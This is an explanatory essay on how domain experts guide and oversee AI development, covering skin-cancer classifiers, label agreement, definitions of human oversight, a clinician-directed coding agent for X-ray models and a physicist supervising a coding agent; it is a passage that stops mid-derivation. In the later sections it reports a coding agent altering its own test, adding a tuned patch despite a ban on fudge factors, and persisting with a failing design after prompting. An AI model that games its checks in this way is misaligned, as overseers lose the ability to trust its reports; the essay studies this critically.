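# Domain experts as supervisors of AI development: what they contribute, how far this is human oversight, and the limits of relying on one expert

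## What a domain expert does in building an AI system

A domain expert is someone trained in the subject an AI system will work on, such as a dermatologist for a program that reads photographs of skin. The expert need not know machine learning. In an expert-in-the-loop workflow, the expert makes or approves decisions while the system is being built. These decisions are made along a pipeline, which is the sequence of defining the task, choosing and labelling data, training a model, evaluating it and putting it to use.

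The practice raises two questions. The first is whether an expert who guides the building of a system thereby provides the human oversight that policy documents call for, which depends on what oversight means. The second is how much can rest on one person. A doctor's misjudgment about a patient harms that patient, but if it concerns a rule for training a classifier, it affects everyone the classifier later assesses.

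### A skin-lesion classifier, step by step

A classifier for skin lesions takes a photograph and flags the lesion if it may be cancer. In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) studied how one such system performed outside the laboratory, across primary care clinics in Australia.

The builders of an AI system must first decide what it should report. *The Development of a Skin Cancer Classification System for Pigmented Skin Lesions* gives two accuracy scores for the same system: 86.2% when it chose among six diagnoses, and 91.5% when it only had to classify lesions as benign or malignant. The second score is higher because mistaking one benign condition for another no longer counts as an error. A dermatologist knows which distinctions matter for treatment. For instance, surgeons remove melanomas, but actinic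 keratosis, a precancerous condition, calls for local therapy. A system that labels both "malignant" leaves out information the doctor needs to choose a treatment.

The expert also helps decide what information the program receives. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, a review, reports a test of 58 dermatologists by Haenssle and colleagues. From a magnified image alone, the dermatologists had a sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) of 86.6% and a specificity (the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared) of 71.3%. With clinical information and further pictures, these rose to 88.9% and 75.7%, though only the gain in specificity was statistically significant. If doctors clear more harmless lesions when they know the patient's history, a developer has some reason to give the program that history too.

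The next step is choosing the images. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images* that melanoma on the hands and feet is the most common type in Asians. They built a dataset of 724 images for that type alone. The melanomas in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* came mainly from fair-skinned patients and from other parts of the body. An engineer judging by the number of images could find either collection adequate, but noticing which patients are missing requires someone who knows the disease.

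Each image also needs a label, which is the answer the program learns from. Yu and colleagues used only lesions whose diagnosis a tissue examination had confirmed. That is strong evidence, but it exists only for lesions that were removed, and doctors usually leave a mole in place if it worries nobody. The label for such a mole has to come from follow-up or a dermatologist's visual assessment, and the expert must decide how much proof is enough. When developers later score the system, they use the same kind of label as the reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct.

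Developers can usually trade missed cancers against false alarms by moving the threshold, the probability at which the program raises a flag. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging for Early Detection* lists two settings for a melanoma classifier by Brinker and colleagues, one with 74.1% sensitivity and 86.5% specificity, the other with 87.5% sensitivity and 60% specificity. If a clinic examined 1,000 lesions, of which 100 were melanomas, the more sensitive setting would catch about 13 more melanomas and flag about 240 more harmless lesions, roughly 18 for every extra melanoma. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a late diagnosis and a needless operation each affect a patient, which cannot be determined from the images.

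Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, built dermatologists' judgements into the training itself. They started with a classifier trained on 10,015 images covering seven diagnoses, which detected only 61.4% of melanomas in a separate set of 1,511 images. They then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Dermatologists had drawn up the table of rewards and penalties, with amounts that depended on the disease. The share of melanomas detected rose to 79.5%, mostly because the new model recognised melanomas that the old one had classified as moles. Average accuracy changed little, from 77.8% to 79.2%.

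The experts' values seem to have mattered more than whether they were applied as rewards or as thresholds. When ten experts supplied probability thresholds for the original classifier, these did about as well as rewards at choosing what to excise. Thresholds selected 88.9% of malignant lesions and rewards 88.0%, compared with 78.2% for the classifier alone. When local therapy was also an option, thresholds did better, mismanaging 5.2% of malignant lesions compared with 13.4% for rewards. Rewards did better only in the hardest scenario, monitoring patients with many moles. There the reward-trained model would have removed 34 of 55 early melanomas, compared with 14 for the standard threshold. A lower threshold would have removed 27, but 98 of the 524 patients would have had more than three needless excisions, compared with 23 patients under the reward-trained model.

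Developers usually train several versions of a model, compare them on a validation set, and measure the chosen one on a test set that played no part in the choice. They need the separate test set because the chosen version may have scored best partly by luck on the validation images. All of a patient's images should also go into the same set. Yu and colleagues had 350 melanoma images from 81 patients, an average of more than four each, and a program trained on one photograph of a lesion has an unfair advantage when tested on another photograph of it. The developers of the six-diagnosis system avoided this problem by setting aside 666 patients at random, testing on one image from each, and training on the other 2,885 patients.

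Several models can still score about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes ten skin-condition classifiers that were trained identically except for the random values used to start the last stage. Their accuracy varied more within particular skin types than it did overall. The evidence is thin, because chance could easily explain the spread in three of the four skin types for which the paper reports a test. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.03, and the paper calls the analysis exploratory. Still, it suggests that someone who knows which patients a clinic treats may have grounds to prefer one model over others with similar overall scores. Contestants in the data-science competition behind the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) also chose models on grounds beyond the best validation score.

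Last, someone has to review the system's errors. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* describes an earlier finding that a classifier rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were surgical ink markings beside them, which significantly lowered its specificity. Presumably ink had often appeared beside suspicious moles in the training images, since doctors mark what they plan to cut out. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer for the wrong reason, is called a shortcut. A dermatologist who looks through the false alarms can recognise it at once, but fixing it means going back several steps to the choice of images. Which images to choose also depends on the task. The researchers comparing invasive and in situ melanomas kept their marked images, reasoning that ink mattered less when every lesion in the set was a melanoma that needed excision anyway.

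### Checking one expert's labels against another's

All these measurements depend on the labels. A test score measures only how often the system agrees with them, so if one dermatologist supplied the labels, that dermatologist's errors count as correct answers. The usual check is to have a second expert label the same images independently and measure how often the two agree.

Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Take an invented example with 100 images:

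| | B says positive | B says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says positive | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A says negative | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The experts agree on 40 + 30 = 70 images, so observed agreement is 0.70. Now suppose that each kept their own rate of positives but handed out the labels at random. Both would say "positive" with probability 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and "negative" with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Cohen's kappa, the standard chance-corrected measure for two raters, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

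kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two experts achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both work for larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings.

Correcting for chance matters most when the condition is rare. For example, two experts reviewing 100 images might agree that 2 show melanoma and 90 do not, while each labels 4 others as melanoma that the other does not. They agree on 92% of the images, but chance alone would produce almost 89% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.29. For a disease like melanoma, a high percentage of agreement can therefore hide disagreement about most of the images that either expert calls positive. A high kappa doesn't show that the experts are right either, because two dermatologists who learned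 the same mistaken rule from the same teacher will agree very well.

### Labelling, setting objectives, approving and grading

The dermatologist's part in this pipeline is really several jobs, and a mistake does different damage in each.

An expert who labels images judges them one at a time. A single mistake among ten thousand has little effect, but the program learns the expert's habits, such as calling every borderline mole benign. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes labelled datasets as a common way to bring in expertise in fields such as healthcare and law, where expert judgement defines what is correct. It also notes that a fixed dataset adapts badly when the professional setting keeps changing.

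Setting objectives takes far less of the expert's time and affects much more of the model's behaviour. One penalty in the table that Barata and colleagues used changes how the model treats every melanoma. The table is short and anyone can read it, and the researchers count this openness as a benefit. They concede that they included only physicians' preferences, not patients'. When they compared thresholds and rewards, they mostly used the median of the ten experts' values, which keeps one person's unusual opinion from deciding the outcome.

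*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a design for software that lets AI agents call on people. It treats approving or rejecting an agent's proposed action, supplying context or corrections, and monitoring as three separate tasks. The distinction is also useful in AI development, because an expert who can only approve or reject proposals may stop a bad training plan but cannot choose a better one that nobody proposed.

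Experts can grade a system's output or help write the criteria for grading it, but this changes the system only when somebody acts on the grades. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which somebody did. A company's first customer-support chatbot drew its answers from manuals, and those answers often differed from how support staff actually solved problems. The team rebuilt the chatbot around written procedures and gave the staff a web interface where they could change what it said by updating topics, and log questions it had failed to resolve.

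One person often does several of these jobs, which makes relying on a single expert risky. If the dermatologist who labelled the training images also labels the test images and reviews the failures, a good result may show only that the system has learned the dermatologist's opinions.

### Expert guidance and human oversight

"Human-in-the-loop" is a much wider term than "expert-in-the-loop". The systematic review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) applies it wherever human input has a practical effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance. That includes someone paid to label street signs and a bank clerk who confirms a flagged payment. "Expert-in-the-loop" requires a person who knows the subject, and it usually refers only to development. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026)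 counts experts as in the loop when they take an active part in designing, labelling, checking and governing the data and the model's output. It proposes to measure this from the number of experts and the number of pipeline stages in which they take part, which would not show whether anyone had to do what the experts said.

Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) warn in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* that human agency and human oversight are not interchangeable. Agency is the broad idea that people should stay in control of the important parts of their lives. When an AI system is involved, this means that they can make their own informed decisions, including to disagree with the system. Oversight is narrower and means that people watch how a system works, interpret what it does, and can intervene, override it or stop it. Kowald and colleagues treat oversight as one way of supporting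 agency, but oversight alone is not always enough. For example, a hospital might supervise a classifier closely while its patients never learn that a program had a part in their diagnosis.

The best-known division of oversight comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission set up in 2018. Its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name three approaches, and the group repeats the definitions in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). Human-in-the-loop, in this stricter sense, means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. Human-in-command means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use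 it.

For the skin-lesion classifier, a doctor who reviews every flagged photograph is in the loop. A team that shaped the design and now monitors the error rate is on the loop, and the hospital board that can withdraw the program is in command. The dermatologist who helped to build it meets only half of the definition of "on the loop", having intervened during the design cycle but not monitored the system afterwards. Kowald and colleagues use "in-the-loop" more broadly to include intervention in the steps of the underlying algorithm, and the same dermatologist would qualify under that definition.

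Supervising development and overseeing a system in use are different kinds of work. During development, an expert sees a sample of past cases, has time to think, and can change the labels, the penalties or the model. A doctor using the system in a clinic has one patient to treat and can overrule one answer, but usually cannot change the program. Some faults appear only in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges* also tested ten models for diabetic eye disease, which again differed only in their random starting values. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. An expert who approved one of them on images from familiar cameras would have had no warning that its performance might differ on the new type. This is one reason the EU's legal duty of oversight for high-risk systems applies to the period of use.

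Decisions made during development affect the diagnoses clinicians later make with the system. Barata and colleagues asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images with and without AI help. The dermatologists recognised 62.4% of melanomas unaided, 69.4% when shown the original classifier's probabilities, and 83.9% when shown those of the reward-trained model. They had the final say on each diagnosis, but their answers still shifted with the penalties other dermatologists had chosen during development. The shift was for the better in this case, but the effects of badly chosen penalties would also have reached them through the model.

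Assessing a system built this way involves finding out what the expert decided, what effect that had, and who could catch the expert's mistakes. In the skin-cancer study, the dermatologists drew up a table of penalties for each kind of error, which changed the model's sensitivity for melanoma by 18 percentage points. Some mistakes in the table would have been hard to catch. The test set could expose penalties that ruined the model's accuracy, but it could not show that the penalty for a needless operation was too low, and the patients who might have objected had no part in drawing up the table.

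## A clinician directs a coding agent to build an X-ray model

A doctor who wants to help build an AI system usually works with engineers, and the two sides can misunderstand each other. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* (Hoebers, Wee and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce these misunderstandings by teaching doctors how developers train and test models. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) explores whether doctors could rely less on engineers. In its prototype, developed mainly at University Hospital Aachen, a clinician describes the model in ordinary language to a coding agent, a language-model system that writes, runs and revises code with little human input. The agent then builds the model. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers tried it on 12 medical-imaging tasks.

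### From a request to a specification

Some of the requests were only a sentence or two long. One was for a model to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, with the instruction to "try your best to not miss a single case". If that instruction were taken literally, a program that flags every mole would satisfy it.

The agent first turns the request into a structured specification. This records the type of task, the clinical objective, the clinician's attitude to risk (for instance, whether a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm), the input, the desired output and the measures for scoring the model. One measure becomes the primary metric, which is used to choose which version of the model to keep. The clinician can question or correct the specification before approving it.

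A common primary metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Engineers still contribute, because the agent works from instruction files that contain their knowledge. The files include instructions to choose a primary metric that fits the doctor's attitude to risk and to keep each patient's images in one set where the data allow. They also include a warning against shrinking mammograms below 1024 × 1024 pixels, which could erase tiny calcium deposits. The agent may only discuss the project until the clinician sends a fixed starting sentence. According to the files, this gives clinicians room to work out what they need, "which is often not what they first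 asked for".

A doctor reading the specification has a good chance of catching a misunderstood goal. If the agent wrote "no specific constraints" under risk for a doctor who is afraid of missing melanomas, the mistake would be obvious. The primary metric is harder to check, because judging whether AUROC serves the clinical purpose requires some knowledge of statistics, and the agent is instructed to assume that the user may know little about AI.

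### Thirty changes judged by one number

Once the clinician approves, the agent builds a simple working model as a baseline. It then makes one change to the code, trains the model for up to 30 minutes and scores it on the validation set. If the primary metric improves, the agent keeps the change. If the score is equal or worse, or the program crashes, it returns to the previous version. It can repeat this up to 30 times, for about 15 hours of training, and may stop early only after 15 attempts. It keeps a record of failures to guide later attempts.

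The metric's calculation stays fixed throughout, so the agent cannot make a model look better by changing how it measures success. However, the agent wrote the evaluation code itself before the loop began, and a mistake in that code would distort every comparison. Even if the test is correct, a coding agent can pass it for the wrong reason.

The loop can find fairly sophisticated solutions. In one task, the agent had to detect wrist fractures when only 425 training images had boxes drawn around the fractures. Another 7,637 were labelled only as having a fracture or not. According to an earlier version of the paper, the agent trained a "teacher" model on the first group and used its predictions to add boxes to the second. Precision, the share of flagged fractures that were real, fell from 0.963 to 0.939, but the model missed far fewer fractures. That was the aim of the request, so the trade-off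 was reasonable. The loop would also keep a version with a bad trade-off, because the agent records the other measures but isn't allowed to use them to choose between versions.

The test set plays no part in these choices. Zhao and colleagues' abstract describes it as never exposed to the agent, which is slightly overstated, because the instructions tell the agent to run the final model on it once, after the loop. The instructions forbid any further tuning after that, even if the result is bad.

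### Removing a shortcut that the clinician named

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows up on later X-rays, so it is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on drains can score well and still fail the patients who most need it, those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet.

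The earlier version of the paper shows how strong this shortcut can be. In SIIM-ACR, a public collection of chest X-rays, 59.9% of the training images with a pneumothorax appeared to show a drain, compared with 10.2% of those without. A rule based only on the presence of a drain reached an AUROC of 0.746 on the test images. The agent apparently obtained this result while inspecting the data before training, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the test set hidden from it.

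In the current version, the clinician named the drain problem in the request. The agent was to train the model on ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health with 86,524 images for training and validation. The images had labels for pneumothorax but none for drains, so the agent had no direct way to correct for drains or measure their influence. It proposed building a second model to detect drains and using its predictions in place of the missing labels, and the clinician approved.

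The drain detector learned from NEATX, a dataset in which non-experts had marked drains on some of the ChestX-ray14 images. On NEATX images held back for testing, it found every drain and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. The agent set a low detection threshold of 0.05, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer drains. The detector's "no drain" labels are therefore fairly trustworthy, at least on X-rays like those it learned from.

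With these labels, the agent could rebalance the training data by drawing equally from all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. At the percentages in SIIM-ACR, a set of 1,000 images with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without would include about 599 with a drain in the first group and 102 in the second. In that set, 85% of the images with a drain would show a pneumothorax, compared with only 31% of the images without a drain. After rebalancing, both percentages would be 50%, so the drain would no longer help the model predict the diagnosis.

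The agent's recipe in the earlier version also included adversarial training, which discourages the model from storing information about drains. The model has shared layers that turn an X-ray into a set of numbers, and two smaller parts that use those numbers, one to predict pneumothorax and the other to predict drains. Normally, training would adjust the shared layers to help both parts. Here the agent reversed the correction coming from the drain predictor, so that the shared layers changed to make drains harder to predict. If L_p is the error in predicting pneumothorax and L_d the error in predicting drains, the shared layers learn to reduce

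L_p − λL_d

where λ sets how strongly the model is penalised for retaining information about drains. The agent settled on 0.3, after finding that 0.1 did little and that higher values made training unstable. Rebalancing makes this method safer. If drains and disease still went together in the training data, removing every trace of drains could also remove some of what the model had learned about the disease.

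Zhao and colleagues measured the effect using partial correlation, which shows how closely the model's scores follow the presence of drains after accounting for the true diagnosis. The adjustment is needed because many patients with a drain do have a pneumothorax, so even a model that ignored drains would tend to give higher scores to images that contain them. The partial correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The proportion of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. These percentages don't show whether the total number of false alarms fell.

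The most useful result is the AUROC on images without drains, where the model cannot use the shortcut. It improved in every cohort. On the images from Nagoya in Japan, it rose from 0.701 to 0.898, so the model ranked a sick patient above a healthy one about 90% of the time instead of 70%. Improvement at another hospital is much better evidence than improvement on the developers' own data, because a model that had only learned patterns specific to that data would be unlikely to improve elsewhere.

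One of the five external cohorts, SIIM-ACR, is not fully independent because it shares its source with the training data. It is a subset of ChestX-ray14, according to *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation*. The training labels are also imperfect, because software extracted them from radiology reports. For *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, two emergency medicine specialists had to review the 5,302 images labelled "pneumothorax" to find ones that actually showed it.

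A further weakness is that nobody checked the drain labels by hand in any of the cohorts. The same detector supplied the labels for training and for measuring success, so if it failed to recognise a type of drain used in Nagoya, the model could still rely on that drain and the measurements might not reveal it. A radiologist can usually recognise a chest drain quickly, so checking 200 random images from each hospital would have been a modest job. If none of a hospital's 200 labels were wrong, its label error rate would probably be below 1.5%. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, an earlier hospital study of the same kind of bias, used a slower method, checking its X-rays for pneumothorax by hand and training the model with annotations within the images.

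The result was weaker in the earlier version of the experiment, which used SIIM-ACR as the training data. Partial correlation fell only from 0.48 to 0.26, and 31% of false alarms were still on images with drains, about three times the expected share. The two versions used different data, so their results are not directly comparable, but a clinician cannot assume that asking the agent to remove a shortcut will remove most of it.

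### Who was supervising whom

The agent sometimes asked the clinician to clarify an unclear request, or pointed out that a request depended on labels that did not exist. Its instructions require it to identify infeasible or underspecified requests. A doctor who had never trained a model might not have realised that the missing drain labels were a problem, let alone known how to replace them.

The clinician knew why a drain was misleading and decided that the model should not depend on it, while the agent supplied information about the data and techniques that might help. When the agent proposed the drain detector, the clinician could judge whether the idea made medical sense but had little basis for judging the threshold or the quality of the labels, so approving the plan required some trust in the agent.

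The design also makes close supervision harder. The agent's instructions are to leave out implementation details unless the clinician asks for them or needs them to understand the result, and not to stop during the loop to ask whether to continue. The clinician can interrupt but does not have to stay online, and receives an email when the work is finished. This falls short of the strict meaning of "human-in-the-loop", in which a person can intervene in every decision cycle. In practice, the clinician makes decisions at the start and reviews the result at the end.

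### A mistake in the user guide

When the model is finished, the agent writes a user guide for it. Zhao and colleagues include an extract from the pneumothorax guide, and much of it is sensible. The extract describes the model as an aid to radiologists, rules out its use for children, and warns that nobody has validated it for patients who already have a drain.

The advice on the threshold, however, seems backwards. According to the guide, the default setting favours specificity, with about 60% sensitivity and 84% specificity, because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, this setting would miss 40 and raise about 144 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch some of those 40. The clinician may have had a good reason to prefer specificity, such as a department already overwhelmed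 by alerts, but the guide does not give one.

Sensitivity was 68% on pneumothorax images without a drain and 55% on those with one. Since the overall figure was 60%, roughly three in five of these images must have shown a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. The 68% figure is more relevant to the emergency screening that the guide recommends, but it still means missing about a third of cases.

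The improvement loop might not have caught this mistake. AUROC, the primary metric in the earlier version of the experiment, summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not measure whether the chosen threshold suits the clinic. Noticing the problem takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a clinician is the right person to do it. Yet the passage appears in the paper's opening figure as an example of the agent's guidance, so apparently everyone who reviewed it missed the contradiction.

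### How far the evidence goes

Six clinicians tried the system through a website with datasets already loaded, then rated ten statements about it. All six found communication efficient and agreed that the agent understood their clinical goals. Only three wanted extensive external testing before clinical use, although the abstract gives the impression that all six did. These answers show that the system was pleasant enough to use, but not whether the clinicians would have noticed a badly chosen metric or a faulty drain label. A study could test that by planting such errors in the specifications.

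The study also does not compare this approach with an ordinary development team. Zhao and colleagues compared models before and after the agent's changes, and compared how well the pneumothorax model and general medical models locate the disease. Neither comparison shows whether a radiologist and an engineer would have built something better, or how long they would have taken. The user study recorded waiting time only until the first working program appeared, before the long improvement loop began.

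The step from request to specification also lacks a systematic test, although every later step depends on it. A useful test would give the agent many requests with known intentions and count how often its choice of metric matched them. The 12 tasks are too few to settle this, and a good final score doesn't help if the agent has optimised the wrong thing.

The agent removed the shortcut that the clinician had named, but a model may also pick up on the type of scanner, the position of the patient or the way one hospital labels its images. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that the drain experiment does not show that the agent can find unknown shortcuts on its own. The improvement in Nagoya is encouraging because some local shortcuts would have stopped working there, but shortcuts common to all the hospitals could remain. The clinician's contribution was valuable because drains are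 a well-known problem, but one doctor's list of known problems will have gaps.

### A similar system for scientists

*From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui, 2026) describes a related framework, DDAP, for scientists without AI training. It guides the user through defining the problem, describing the available computers, designing the pipeline and generating the code. DDAP proposes five pipelines, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and does not refine them afterwards, whereas the Aachen agent improves one program through repeated trials. The researchers compared the best of the five pipelines with published models built by experts.

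| Task | Measure | DDAP | Expert-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying pests on jute plants | F1 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Sorting images of waste | F1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Grouping product titles | F1 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| Classifying product titles | Accuracy | 96.8% | 95% |
| Predicting stock-market direction | Accuracy | 79% | 68% |
| Estimating severity of Parkinson's disease | Average error (lower is better) | 2.66 | 6.00 |

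F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, with a best possible score of 1. DDAP came fairly close to the experts on the two image tasks and beat them on three others, though some of these wins should be treated with caution. The accuracies for product titles and the stock market are validation scores for the best of five attempts, and scores selected this way tend to be too high. The Parkinson's result comes from 5,875 voice recordings, and the paper does not explain whether recordings from the same patient could appear in both training and test data. If they could, the model might have recognised voices instead of measuring the disease.

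No scientists took part in these tests. Ali and colleagues simulated them by taking each problem description from a published paper, where experts had already worked out what to predict and which data to use. A real user might struggle most with that step. The failure at grouping product titles would also be harder to spot in real use. The researchers knew that all five pipelines did badly because they had the correct groups to compare against. A scientist grouping new data would usually have no correct groups to check against, and would have to spot the failure from the pipeline's groups alone.

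## A physicist supervises an agent writing scientific software

Scientists who rewrite an existing program have an advantage over those who explore new data, because they can compare the new program's results with the old one's. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a project that relied on this check. Nguyen, a physicist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code while it wrote CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, the agent produced about 2,100 lines of code that reproduced the results of an established program, CLASS-PT, to within about 1%, with a largest error of 1.43% in the published comparison. CLAX-PT also calculates how its predictions change when the inputs change, which makes fitting the theory to observations much faster.

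Nguyen logged the problems that came up and later classified them by how much help the agent had needed. In two episodes, the comparison with CLASS-PT was not enough, and the agent solved the problem only when Nguyen drew on his knowledge of the physics.

### Why the blurring depends on direction

Cosmologists describe the clustering of galaxies with a power spectrum, which gives the strength of clustering at each scale. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint regular pattern in the distribution of matter, which appears as ripples in the power spectrum. Large-scale flows of matter have since blurred the pattern and weakened the ripples, an effect physicists call damping.

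To map galaxies in three dimensions, astronomers work out each galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light. A galaxy's own motion towards or away from the Earth also changes its redshift, which shifts its apparent position along the line of sight. The pattern therefore looks more blurred in that direction than across it. Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026), in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*, give the formula for this effect, which they credit to earlier work. The main part of it is

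Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] Σ²

where Σ² is the strength of the damping without the distortion and f measures how fast cosmic structure grows. The direction is given by μ, which is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it. (The formula has a second term, but it is zero in both of these directions.) Along the line of sight, the damping strength is (1 + f)² times what it is across it. With f = 0.7, for example, it would be almost three times as large.

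CLAX-PT calculates nine spectra, three without the redshift distortion and six with it. The six are the monopole, quadrupole and hexadecapole for matter and the same three for galaxies. The monopole is the average over all directions, while the quadrupole and hexadecapole describe how clustering varies with direction.

### The rules of the project

Nguyen set up the supervision before the agent wrote any code, adapting the method from an Anthropic project in which 16 agents built a C compiler. The main safeguard was the oracle test, which compares a program's output with that of a trusted reference program, here CLASS-PT. The tests came before the code, so the agent always had the correct numbers to aim for.

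The agent started each session with no memory of the previous ones, so it kept a change log of what it had tried and what had failed or worked. Tests printed no more than 20 lines, because long reports would have used up the limited amount of text the model can handle at once. When a bug had several plausible causes, Nguyen ran sessions in parallel to investigate them.

Nguyen also banned "fudge factors", numbers chosen only to make a test pass. The agent was supposed to treat even a 0.2% error as a sign of a real bug. The tests had to cover several sets of cosmological parameters, since a program can match the reference at one setting through tuning alone.

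The compiler project needed no such rules. As Nguyen points out, a compiler that always gives the right output is correct. A physics program also has to calculate its numbers by a valid method, because scientists will run it at settings nobody has tested.

### Who solved the 15 problems

The agent fixed most routine problems alone. It had stored a matrix in the wrong order, spaced a grid evenly instead of logarithmically, and left out parts of the calculation for redshift distortion. In each case a test showed a clear numerical error, and the agent compared intermediate results with the reference until it found the source. Nguyen sped up two other fixes by noticing that a result had the wrong overall size. Tests that compared only the shapes of curves had missed this.

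By the physicist's count, the agent solved 10 of the 15 logged problems on its own, he helped it solve 2 faster, and 3 required his intervention. The paper's appendix lists the events individually, but its table does not quite match the main text.

| | Main text | Appendix table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 problems | 11 rows |
| Speeded up by the physicist | A wrong unit factor and a wrong power of the wavenumber | The same wrong power and a set of wrong coefficients |
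| Needed the physicist | The redesign, rejecting a patch, and finding the formula to replace it | The redesign, and rejecting and replacing the patch (one row) |

One of the 11 rows records the agent introducing a faulty patch, which doesn't really count as solving a problem. Another records a change to a test. The hexadecapole passes through zero, where a tiny error is an enormous percentage of the true value, so the new test measured errors relative to the spectrum's largest value. That was sensible, but somebody should review such changes, since an agent that can alter its own tests can also make them easier to pass.

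The agent solved between eight and ten problems alone, depending on how one treats these two rows and the disputed unit factor. Nguyen considers any total from 13 to 15 defensible, because a reader could leave out the change to the test or count the patch's introduction and removal as one event. Under any of these counts, the agent handled most of the problems, and a few hard ones took up most of the time.

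### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

After about 24 sessions, the three spectra without redshift distortion agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1%. The other six were off by 8% to 86%, and the agent spent the next 33 sessions trying to fix them.

The trouble came from building the program around averages calculated in advance. To calculate a quadrupole, for instance, a program takes a weighted average of the clustering over all directions. Without damping, the clustering depends on direction in a simple way, so a programmer can work out the averages once and store them in tables. If the damping is equal in all directions, the program can multiply the stored average by the damping. When the damping varies with direction, the program has to apply it before averaging, so the stored tables give the wrong answer.

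The agent had chosen stored tables. It adjusted their coefficients, added terms and compared them one by one with the reference, but each change that improved one spectrum made another worse, and no set of coefficients could have fixed all six.

The agent's initial choice was reasonable. CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation, and the agent had found both without being asked. The simpler one uses stored tables and damping that does not depend on direction, while the other includes direction-dependent damping and corrects for a geometric distortion. The agent copied the simpler version because the tests did not involve that distortion. Its mistake was to keep relying on this choice after evidence against it had accumulated over many sessions.

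Nguyen first gave the agent a general prompt, saying that "the current architecture may be the wrong frame" and asking it to reconsider the design instead of tuning coefficients. The agent reaffirmed the design and kept tuning. Nguyen then explained that the damping depends on direction, and proposed calculating the full spectrum at a set of angles and averaging the results numerically. The agent recognised that the second version in CLASS-PT was the relevant one and completed the redesign in a single session. The errors fell to about 1–2%, with four of the six spectra already below 1%.

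The oracle tests had been failing throughout, so it was clear that something was wrong, even though Nguyen describes the design flaw as invisible to oracle testing. The tests could not distinguish a bad coefficient from a bad design, and the agent kept assuming the cause was a bad coefficient.

It is harder to say how much help the agent needed. Nguyen emphasises the physical concept, but he also proposed the new structure. A session with a different coding tool the day before the redesign shows that he was already thinking about calculating the spectra angle by angle. The agent might have found the redesign from the concept alone, or from a suggestion to look again at the second version of the calculation, but Nguyen did not test either possibility. He suggests comparing the results of giving stuck agents a general prompt, a physical concept or a pointer to the relevant code.

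The delay was also partly due to the supervision. Direction-dependent damping was established physics, and Nguyen could have mentioned it much earlier, but he had decided to step in only after several sessions without progress. He had the powers that human oversight requires, but the agent still kept pursuing the wrong approach for most of the 33 sessions.

### A tuned number that passed every test

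After the redesign, only the two quadrupoles still failed, with errors of about 1–2%. The agent traced them to the simplest part of the prediction, in which the program multiplies the ripples by

e^(−x)(1 + x), where x = Σ²k²

and k is the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller scales. The exponential is the damping. The factor (1 + x) is there because another part of the calculation already includes some of the damping, and the program would otherwise count it twice. For small x, the whole expression is roughly 1 − x²/2, so the part proportional to x has cancelled out.

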